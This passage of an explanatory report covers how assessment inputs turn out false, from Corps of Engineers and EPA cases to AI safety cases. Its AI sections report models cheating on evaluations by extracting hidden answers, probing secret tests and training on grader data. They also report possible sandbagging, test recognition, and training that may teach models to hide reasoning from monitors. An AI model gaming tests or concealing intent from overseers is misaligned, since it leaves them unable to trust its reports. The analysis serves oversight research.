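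The Corps also had a financial reason to prefer construction, since recommending against a project meant giving up the money to build it. The inspector general identified the Corps' reliance on external funding as one cause of its bias, according to Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000). PEER's *Pentagon Report Vindicates Corps Whistleblower* lists three causes from the same investigation: an internal campaign to "Grow the Corps", a budget tied to projects, and a habit of treating the barge industry as a customer. The investigators found that shipping and agribusiness companies had calculated some of the economic benefits for the study.

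General Joe Ballard, who commanded the Corps, replied that only 16 percent of the studies it began led to construction. He added that the lock study was a draft that still had to pass technical, public and policy reviews. His figure makes it hard to argue that the Corps approved everything, but it doesn't show whether analysts rejected the other projects on their merits or they failed for other reasons, such as a lack of money from Congress. The reviews would also have started from the altered numbers.

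Exposure delayed the locks but did not stop them. The Los Angeles Times' *Army Halts Study of Projects on Mississippi River* (2001) reports that the Corps suspended its study the day the National Research Council released its review. The Corps' final plan of September 2004 still included about $2.4 billion of navigation investments, alongside a large environmental restoration programme, and Congress authorised seven longer locks in 2007.

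### Retaliation and pressure at EPA

Sweeney lost his position after his team reached its unwelcome conclusion, but investigators disagreed about why. The Pentagon attributed his removal to concerns that his work was late. The Office of Special Counsel thought he might have lost the post because of his findings. It also told the President that the Army's report did not meet legal requirements, partly because it did not address all the allegations. PEER cites two project managers whose testimony supports Sweeney. One said managers removed him only because he would not let them bend his model to justify the locks, and the other did not think the economic work was behind schedule.

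The evidence of retaliation is firmer at EPA, which reviews new chemicals before companies can sell them. In 2021, a group of EPA scientists alleged that managers had pressed them to make new chemicals look safer and had deleted hazards such as cancer and miscarriage from their assessments. In September 2024, EPA's inspector general reported that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists, Martin Phillips, Sarah Gallagher and William Irwin, through poor performance reviews, a reassignment and the denial of an award. The inspector general's reports did not settle whether anyone had falsified a particular chemical's assessment.

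The inspector general also examined EPA's toxicity assessment of PFBS, an industrial chemical that manufacturers adopted to replace a more persistent one. EPA published the assessment in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. After political appointees intervened late in the process, the assessment gave ranges of toxicity values instead of the single numbers the scientists had proposed. Someone planning a cleanup could have chosen the less protective end of a range. In March 2023 the inspector general found that EPA had departed from its normal review process and had not upheld its commitments to scientific integrity.

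By then EPA had already corrected the PFBS assessment. It withdrew the January version within a month and published a new one in April 2021. A new administration had just taken office, and its appointees had no reason to defend their predecessors' numbers. On the lock study, by contrast, Mudd still commanded the district when Sweeney made his disclosure in February 2000. A year later, Mudd said he would not change any of his decisions.

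In 2019, EPA's pesticide office changed its classification of 1,3-dichloropropene, a gas that farmers use to kill worms in soil, from "likely to be carcinogenic to humans" to "suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential". In July 2022, the inspector general found that the office had not followed its standard procedures and had made its reasoning hard for outsiders to understand, and recommended an external peer review. The inspector general did not decide whether the chemical causes cancer, so calling the new classification a known-false input would go beyond the evidence.

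### Fear that a correction will be used in court

An agency that corrects its own assessment gives its opponents a written admission of error. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, plaintiffs generally cannot use a defendant's repair of a hazard to prove negligence. But many courts do not extend that protection to an internal report analysing what went wrong, and a corrected risk assessment is closer to such a report than to a repair.

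Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether admitting errors leads to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman, Boothman and colleagues, 2010) compared the periods before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole decline, but admitting errors clearly didn't cause a surge in lawsuits.

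The hospital could also settle with an injured patient for money, but opponents of a highway or a dam usually want to stop it, so an agency that admits an error has less to offer them. Its lawyers may reasonably expect a lawsuit whether or not it admits the error, and in that case an early correction helps the agency more. The agencies behind the Monroe toll road lost in court partly because they had denied their error for so long.

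Criminal investigations can delay corrections for a better reason. When EPA investigators suspect a laboratory of fraud, they don't tell the regulators who rely on its results, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Has Not Implemented Adequate Management Procedures to Address Potential Fraudulent Environmental Data* (2014). A warning could alert the suspects or damage an innocent person's reputation. Meanwhile, officials may keep approving drinking water or cleanup plans based on results that investigators suspect are fraudulent.

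### Divided responsibility

The same inspectors looked at eight cases of laboratory fraud that affected state programmes. One state acted at once. Another waited for a "green light" from the federal investigators before checking its data, and a third said nobody had told it about the investigation. When a case closed, the investigators relied on publicity to alert regulators. Each office could believe it had acted properly, even if nobody had re-examined any decisions.

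Checking those decisions can be an enormous job. Intertek Testing Services, which paid a $9 million fine for falsifying results, handled as many as 250,000 samples from 59,000 polluted sites between 1994 and 1997. In such cases, the inspectors wanted EPA to tell everyone who used the data, assess the danger to health and the environment, and revisit decisions that relied on the results.

EPA had written three procedures that partly covered the handling of suspect data. A working group proposed the first in 2001, but EPA never made it official policy. The programme that manages EPA's contract laboratories issued guidance in 2007, which was out of date by 2014. In 2008 EPA adopted an agency-wide policy, which the inspector general had recommended in 2006, but never fully carried it out. When the inspectors surveyed all ten regional offices, most respondents did not know that any policy existed.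 EPA agreed with the findings and promised a revised procedure by 2017. The other federal agencies and the states that the inspectors contacted had no formal process.

A written duty to correct errors therefore achieves little unless it names a person who must act. At Westway, each official left the question to someone else. A rule that made one named official responsible for each important input would have made that harder.

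### The claim that the conclusion would not change

Officials who learn of an error often say that it makes no difference to the result, and sometimes they are right. Analysts can check by rerunning the calculation with other values. Sweeney's team did this in 1998 and found that the near-term parts of its plan hardly depended on the demand curve, but the long-term parts and the timing of construction did. An error in the curve would therefore have mattered for some of the Corps's decisions and not others, so when an official says the conclusion would not change, it is worth asking which decision they mean.

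Like the two small errors in the chemical plant example, a series of changes can also be harmless one by one and decisive together. Suppose a project's benefits are 0.6 times its costs, and officials make four changes that each raise this ratio by 15 percent:

0.60 → 0.69 → 0.79 → 0.91 → 1.05

The project is still unjustified after each of the first three changes, so an analyst who objects to one of them will be told, correctly, that it doesn't affect the conclusion. The fourth change then makes the project look worthwhile. Sweeney's allegation fit this pattern, since he thought the case for longer locks needed all four changes. To test it, reviewers need a list of every change since the last version and have to reverse the changes together as well as one at a time.

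### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on how to get honest reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for two years at 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept the old system.

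Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent staff found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they were inventing numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the researchers had not simply recruited more honest people. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters improved.

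The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not say exactly how much each one contributed. It is also unclear how well the changes would work on officials. Random assignment and central payment would suit the consultants who write environmental statements, since the agency that wants the project often chooses and pays them too. An official correcting her own assessment has no client, but her manager controls her pay and promotion. The closest equivalent for her would be an outside reviewer whom the project's managers could not choose or dismiss. The National Research Council recommended a similar arrangement for the lock study, with an independent panel from outside the Corps and the Defense Department.

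Rechecking is also more limited for forecasts, because nobody can yet measure the demand for barges in 2050 the way an engineer can remeasure a chimney. A reviewer can only check whether the authors had evidence for their inputs and whether they chose those inputs before seeing the results.

### Routine audits of the data

A reviewer can at least check whether a report's conclusions match its own data. In *Using routine, independent, scientific-data audits*, Shrader-Frechette and Meade (2019) propose that independent third parties do this regularly, as accountants do with company accounts. The idea goes back to a 1987 article in Nature by Adil Shamoo and Zoltan Annau. Supporters expect audits to find errors and to discourage them, because people will know that someone may check their work.

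Shrader-Frechette and Meade tried the method on a former Navy weapons site in Pasadena, California, where a developer planned to build 550 apartments. They selected four conclusions from two assessments of about 500 pages each, and reported that the assessments' own data contradicted all four. For example, the developer's consultants wrote that digging up 11 small patches of metal contamination would remove the risk from toxic vapours. Their own samples from at least 89 places outside those patches contained cancer-causing solvents above the permitted level.

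These are two critics' conclusions about one site, and California's regulator had approved the plan. The critics chose the four statements because those seemed most important to a cheap cleanup, so the result can't be used to estimate how often such assessments contradict their data. They call the audit preliminary and did not test whether routine audits deter anyone.

The proposal would still suit many official assessments, because an auditor needs only the report and its underlying data. It would not have caught the soil fraud at Hunters Point, where the data agreed with the conclusions because the samples were false. It would have worked better on the lock study, where an auditor who asked for the data behind N would have found very little.

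### Rewards and immunity for people who report their own errors

Audits rely on someone else finding the error. People who made an error themselves usually know more about it but have more to lose by reporting it. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin, Uzzi and colleagues, 2013) compared the earlier papers of scientists who had to retract an article with closely matched papers by other scientists. After a retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9 percent a year, even for work published up to a decade before. The study found no such loss when the scientists had reported the error themselves.

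The finding is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that reporting your own error protects your reputation. Scientists who report themselves have usually made honest mistakes, while someone else often has to expose a fraud, so readers may be responding to the type of error rather than to who reported it. Scientists' reputations also depend on colleagues around the world, many of whom benefit from an accurate literature. An official's career depends on a few managers who may have wanted the false number, so self-reporting would help only if those managers, or someone above them, valued it.

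Aviation regulators promise in advance not to punish most people who report themselves. In December 1974 a TWA airliner struck a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew descended too early, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

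NASA removes names from reports before sharing them. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, the FAA still records the violation but imposes no fine or suspension on a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days. This immunity covers only inadvertent violations and excludes crimes, accidents and pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that people trust the system. Nobody has run an experiment to measure how many people would have stayed silent without immunity, and voluntary reports can't show how many errors go unreported.

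An agency could adopt a similar rule for risk assessments. An analyst who reported her own mistake within a fixed period would face no discipline, unless she had falsified the number or hidden an earlier error. This would encourage people to report misprints, wrong units and misread tables. It would have done little about the exponent in the lock study, because the officer who chose it did not think he had made a mistake. Confidentiality would also be harder to protect than in aviation. NASA can warn pilots about a confusing approach without identifying the crew, but an agency that corrects an emissions figure has to identify the figure, and only one analyst may have worked on it.

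## How do evaluation inputs in AI safety cases turn out to be false?

Unlike a chimney's emissions, an AI model's ability to deceive its developer cannot be measured with an instrument, so AI safety cases rely on evaluations and on records of how the developer trained the model. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed faults in these inputs. They found some faults only after publication and already knew about others when they published. No evidence has emerged that anyone introduced the faults deliberately.

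### How test results support a safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. To do that, DeepMind reasoned, a model would need two abilities: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, or an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it. DeepMind then used test results to argue that the model lacked at least one of these:

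severe harm requires (stealth AND awareness)

no stealth OR no awareness → no severe harm

Either set of low scores would be enough to support the conclusion, so it can still hold if one set is wrong. It may not hold if a fault affects both sets, for example if the model underperformed on all the tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders who spent about four person-months on the case and had little contact with DeepMind. They looked for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step in the argument if they held. The reviewers judged that the stealth results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack that ability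 in real use. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. DeepMind had also not shown that the model was trying its best on the tests.

The reviewers also questioned the first step of the argument, which relied on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

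The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both incidents were accidents, but someone could have deliberately made the same single change.

These findings mostly concern what conclusions the scores can support, and do not show that DeepMind recorded a score wrongly. The premise about human oversight resembles the claim that Westway's piers had no fish, because DeepMind stated it firmly without having done the work needed to support it. But DeepMind published its argument and its tests, and listed some of the defeaters itself. The reviewers praised this openness and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve the model or written it only as research.

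They also asked how long such a case stays valid. Developers want models to understand their own circumstances better, because that makes the models more useful. A low score can therefore be accurate when a developer publishes it but out of date by the next model, which would call for an update rather than a correction.

### Why the direction of an error matters

In its safety case, DeepMind argues that the model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. Low scores support this kind of inability argument, so an error that lowers them makes the model look safer than it is.

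Let a be the share of tasks a model can really do, r the share of correct answers that the test wrongly rejects, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

score = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

Suppose a developer considers a model safe as long as it can do fewer than 60 percent of the tasks in a hacking test.

| True ability | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Score | Result |
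|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 0% | 56% | A model over the limit appears to be under it |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 62.5% | A model under the limit appears to be over it |
| 70% | 20% | 20% | 62% | The errors partly cancel, and the result is right by luck |

The model in the first row is like the plant that reported 10 tonnes of emissions instead of 15. The second row is closer to Cerritos, where a false figure caused alarm and took up inspectors' time. The effect of an error reverses when a test measures good behaviour, such as refusing to help with a weapon, because accepting wrong answers then makes the model look safer. An auditor therefore needs to know both how large the error is and how the safety case uses the score.

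### Coding tests that failed correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after engineers had screened 1,699 problems from an earlier version. Three experts checked each problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* argued that the company had to examine its evaluations to avoid underestimating or overestimating performance in important risk categories.

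Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the models or the problems were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these problems, or about 82.

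In most of the flawed problems, the tests rejected working code. One problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug and still fail. In another, the tests covered three separate bugs but the description covered only one.

The 59.4 percent rate applies only to the problems that were hard for o3. Still, the 82 flawed problems made up 16.4 percent of the full set. If all of them were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6 percent, so 80.9 percent might have been close to the highest score a model could get without cheating.

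OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them, in some cases word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of these, the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes that helped it guess an unstated requirement. The two errors affect each model differently, so adding a fixed amount to the old scores would not correct them. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

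OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged the tests too weak in 9.4 percent of all 731 tasks, more than twice the agents' figure. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and warned that flawed evaluations can end up "misrepresenting safety cases".

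The best models had reached 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score about 70 percent, so the top score must include passes on broken tasks. Models might have got these passes through weak tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements or copied answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

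An outsider may have noticed the problem too. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a user of the forum LessWrong claims to have audited the whole set, found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this to the maintainers without getting a reply. Nobody appears to have corroborated this account.

Errors of this kind also occur outside programming. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, so scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable.

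### METR's time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it is predicted to complete at a given rate of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 50 and 80 percent success. METR estimates them by fitting a curve to each model's results on about 230 tasks:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. β has a large effect on the 80 percent horizon. If h is 12 hours, the 80 percent horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and 45 minutes when β is 0.5.

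METR's software had been making the curves slightly too flat because it included a penalty on steep slopes, a common statistical technique called regularisation. METR had not intended the penalty to affect the results, and removed its effect on 3 March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explained the mistake 17 days later.

Few tasks in the set are longer than a strong model's horizon, so its curve depends mostly on shorter tasks, where it usually succeeds. METR's mistake flattened the curve, which then fell to 50 percent only at longer task lengths, so METR overstated the 50 percent horizons of recent models. Fixing the mistake cut them by up to 20 percent. The same mistake had generally understated the 80 percent horizons. An inability argument would therefore have looked weaker than it was if the developer cited the 50 percent horizon, and stronger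 if it cited the 80 percent horizon.

METR distinguished this mistake from choices on which reasonable analysts could disagree. Its 50 percent horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Oddly, if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped to 9 hours, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. Excluding METR's public tasks would reduce the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, although Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. Allowing for noise in the estimated task lengths might reduce the horizon by 25 to 40 percent.

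Some of this uncertainty was public from the start. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) disclosed in January that the organisation had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Readers could allow for this when they used the figures, but they could not see the regularisation mistake in the published results.

Most of the alternative methods METR tried would lower recent 50 percent horizons, so the published figures may err on the cautious side for an inability argument. They are still not conservative inputs, because METR was trying to give its best estimate and did not choose high values to be safe.

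### When a model cheats on the test

METR knew about a more serious problem when it published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the secret tests. METR (2026) reported three time horizons, one for each way of counting these attempts.

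| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats may be unable to solve the task honestly, or it may have found a quicker way to pass. Counting every such attempt as a failure can understate its ability, so 11.3 hours is the least cautious figure for an inability argument. METR gave all three figures and explained the difference, so it did not publish a false input. A developer that quoted only the 11.3 hours in a safety case would mislead readers by leaving out the uncertainty METR disclosed.

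METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, so an independent evaluation depended partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

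Anthropic had the same problem when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026. In one test, the model moved most of its computation outside the part of the program being timed. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, says the company left such trials out of the final scores and had people check the highest scores. This avoids rewarding cheating, but leaving out attempts can make the remaining estimate much less certain, as METR's figures show.

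### Reasoning that the reward code could see

Some inputs to a safety case describe how a developer trained its model. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of deception or cheating. During reinforcement learning, software scores each of the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers who want to use the reasoning as evidence generally try to keep it from affecting the score.

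In its alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected tasks in operating a computer screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so any earlier assessment of those two models that assumed the scoring code had no access to their reasoning contained a false input.

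If the scoring code penalises a model whose reasoning mentions a plan to cheat, the model can improve its score by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down. Researchers who later find nothing suspicious can't tell which happened. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden aim, and that such a model would reveal it in writing during testing 90 percent of the time. If researchers then find nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If training has reduced the disclosure rate to 50 percent, the chance after finding nothing is about 5 percent.

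Nobody knows how large the effect was on Mythos Preview. The code had access to the reasoning, but Anthropic did not say how often that changed a score. Anthropic thought it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* pointed out that this was at least the second independent incident. A different error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to scoring in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, had also been exposed to scoring, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. Redwood, which studies how to control AI systems, argued that Anthropic should have changed its process after the earlier error.

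It suggested that staff could have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the scoring code. The arithmetic supports this. If 8 percent of episodes are affected, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one is:

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%

An inspector would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing an error that affects 0.01 percent of samples, and would also need to know that exposed reasoning was a fault. A more thorough check would be to change only the reasoning and see whether the score changes. Redwood guessed that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to build, and described its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as speculation.

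Redwood also conceded that Anthropic's risk report relied little on the model's reasoning, and it did not regard the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. To assess the training process, Anthropic relied more on monitoring the training data and checking that its training tasks did not reward seeking power. It had tested part of that monitoring on known cases of cheating and caught about 90 percent of them. The exposure therefore weakened one kind of evidence but did not overturn the report's conclusion. It would matter more to a developer whose safety case depended on reading its models' reasoning.

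The post's author suspected that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's, but thought these incidents were not the main cause. If he is right, fixing the error would not fully restore the value of the evidence.

### Revised system cards and launch scores

Developers correct some errors in the system cards they publish with their models. Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and added a changelog the next day. The company had corrected two model names, removed a quotation that actually came from Opus 4.6, clarified the name of a capability index, and brought its summary of an outside group's findings into line with the group's latest report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also has a changelog at the top. Readers who used the first version of a card can use its changelog to check whether a change affects their work.

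The Mythos Preview card contained a more important correction. Anthropic had found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens (units of roughly a word or less) even when they could handle a million, which could have understated their ability on long research tasks. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6, published the updated scores and said that its earlier conclusions still held. That is plausible, since recent models had already passed nearly all the thresholds in these tests. Anthropic no longer used the results to show that a model couldn't dramatically speed up AI research.

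OpenAI was less open about changes to the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post from 3 September with the version online the next day.

| Published score | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
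| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model states false information. For several hours, the changes made Astra look more accurate and widened its lead in mathematics. Other changes favoured competitors. On a test of medical questions, for example, Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6 to 58.1 percent, and the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 54.5 to 56.4 percent.

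OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. It would not disclose why it had withdrawn the first version of the post, but said the reason had nothing to do with the scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift just before a launch because developers are still changing the model and its settings. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted that a company can also rerun tests under different conditions until the scores improve. The archived pages show when the scores changed, but not which explanation is right.

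Some of the differences came from the test setup. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9 percent with one set of supporting software and about 63 percent with the standard set. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the organisation behind the test will publish both results side by side. Neither score is false if readers know which software the model used.

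GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. OpenAI then considered restoring the lower score because the higher one came from a reasoning setting that customers could not buy. The lower score is more useful to customers comparing products, but a safety case about what the model can do inside OpenAI should use the higher one if staff can use that setting. A correction that makes a score fairer for advertising could therefore cause a safety case to understate what the model can do.

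### Models that may recognise a test

A test can work as designed and still give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. It might follow rules more carefully or "sandbag" (underperform on purpose), either of which would make it look safer.

According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that it suspected it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from behavioural testing. The model had not written this suspicion in its reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed it. The figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 29 percent of the tests.

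Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that its models might recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). The company has tried to make tests more realistic by basing them on transcripts of real internal work. It also plans to keep using evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after release.

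When a model may have recognised that it was being tested, its scores are uncertain but not known to be false, because nobody has shown which scores are wrong or by how much. In the coding audits, by contrast, engineers could point to a particular test and show that it rejected working code. A score would become a known-false input if researchers reran the test in a form the model did not recognise and it did much better, because the developer would then know that the original score had understated the model's ability.

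## Who is legally bound to correct an AI safety case today?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that forbid AI developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. None of these laws expressly requires a developer to correct a safety claim it honestly believed at the time. The EU comes closer to requiring corrections. Its AI Act requires developers to keep their technical documentation up to date, and those that have signed its code of practice promise to revise a risk report if the reasoning behind it fails.

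In the earlier example, the hacking test has a safety limit of 60 percent. The developer publishes the score of 56 percent and releases the model. A month later, its staff discover that the test rejected correct answers and that the real score is 70 percent. The developer now knows the input is false, and the error is material, but what it must do depends on where it operates and what it has promised.

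### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human oversight.

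A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about this risk or how it manages the risk. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Publishing the 56 percent score was therefore lawful if the developer believed it and had good reason to trust the test. The Act does not expressly withdraw that protection when staff learn that the score is wrong.

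But if the developer repeats the score in its next report, it makes a new statement and can no longer claim good faith. Similarly, the federal analyst may stay silent about an old emissions figure but commits a crime if she certifies it again. California's attorney general could argue that a company repeats a statement each day it leaves that statement on its website, but this argument appears to be untested.

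The Act's reporting deadlines don't require a developer to correct a faulty test result in its public report. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but correcting a test does not modify the model. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but that term covers events such as a death caused by loss of control, not a faulty evaluation. A developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it "may file an amended report" but does not have to. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Such a summary might give officials a corrected hacking score while the public report still showed the old one.

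The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from a large developer, so smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban but not to this fine. Late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

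A duty to correct can still arise indirectly. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and can be fined for failing to follow it. A company that promises in its framework to correct false results is therefore bound to do so. The risk of a fine also gives company lawyers a reason to keep such a promise vague or leave it out.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that a ban on false statements encourages companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. The objection is fair for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. It applies less to the mandatory reports, although a company can keep those short and redact them to protect trade secrets or security.

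### What SB 53 does for staff

The employee who finds the error has no personal duty under SB 53 to report it, but she has some protection if she does. This protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to correct the problem. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

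That condition leaves a gap when the company made an honest mistake and now refuses to correct it. The refusal may not break the Act, so the employee may have to show that the danger is catastrophic. A score of 70 percent against a limit of 60 might show this if the test measures attacks on power grids, but probably not if it measures attacks on ordinary websites. California's general whistleblower law also applies, but it too depends largely on a suspected breach of law.

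Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for employees to report concerns, update the reporting employee monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to a reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, even though developers often rely on outside testers.

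### New York and Illinois

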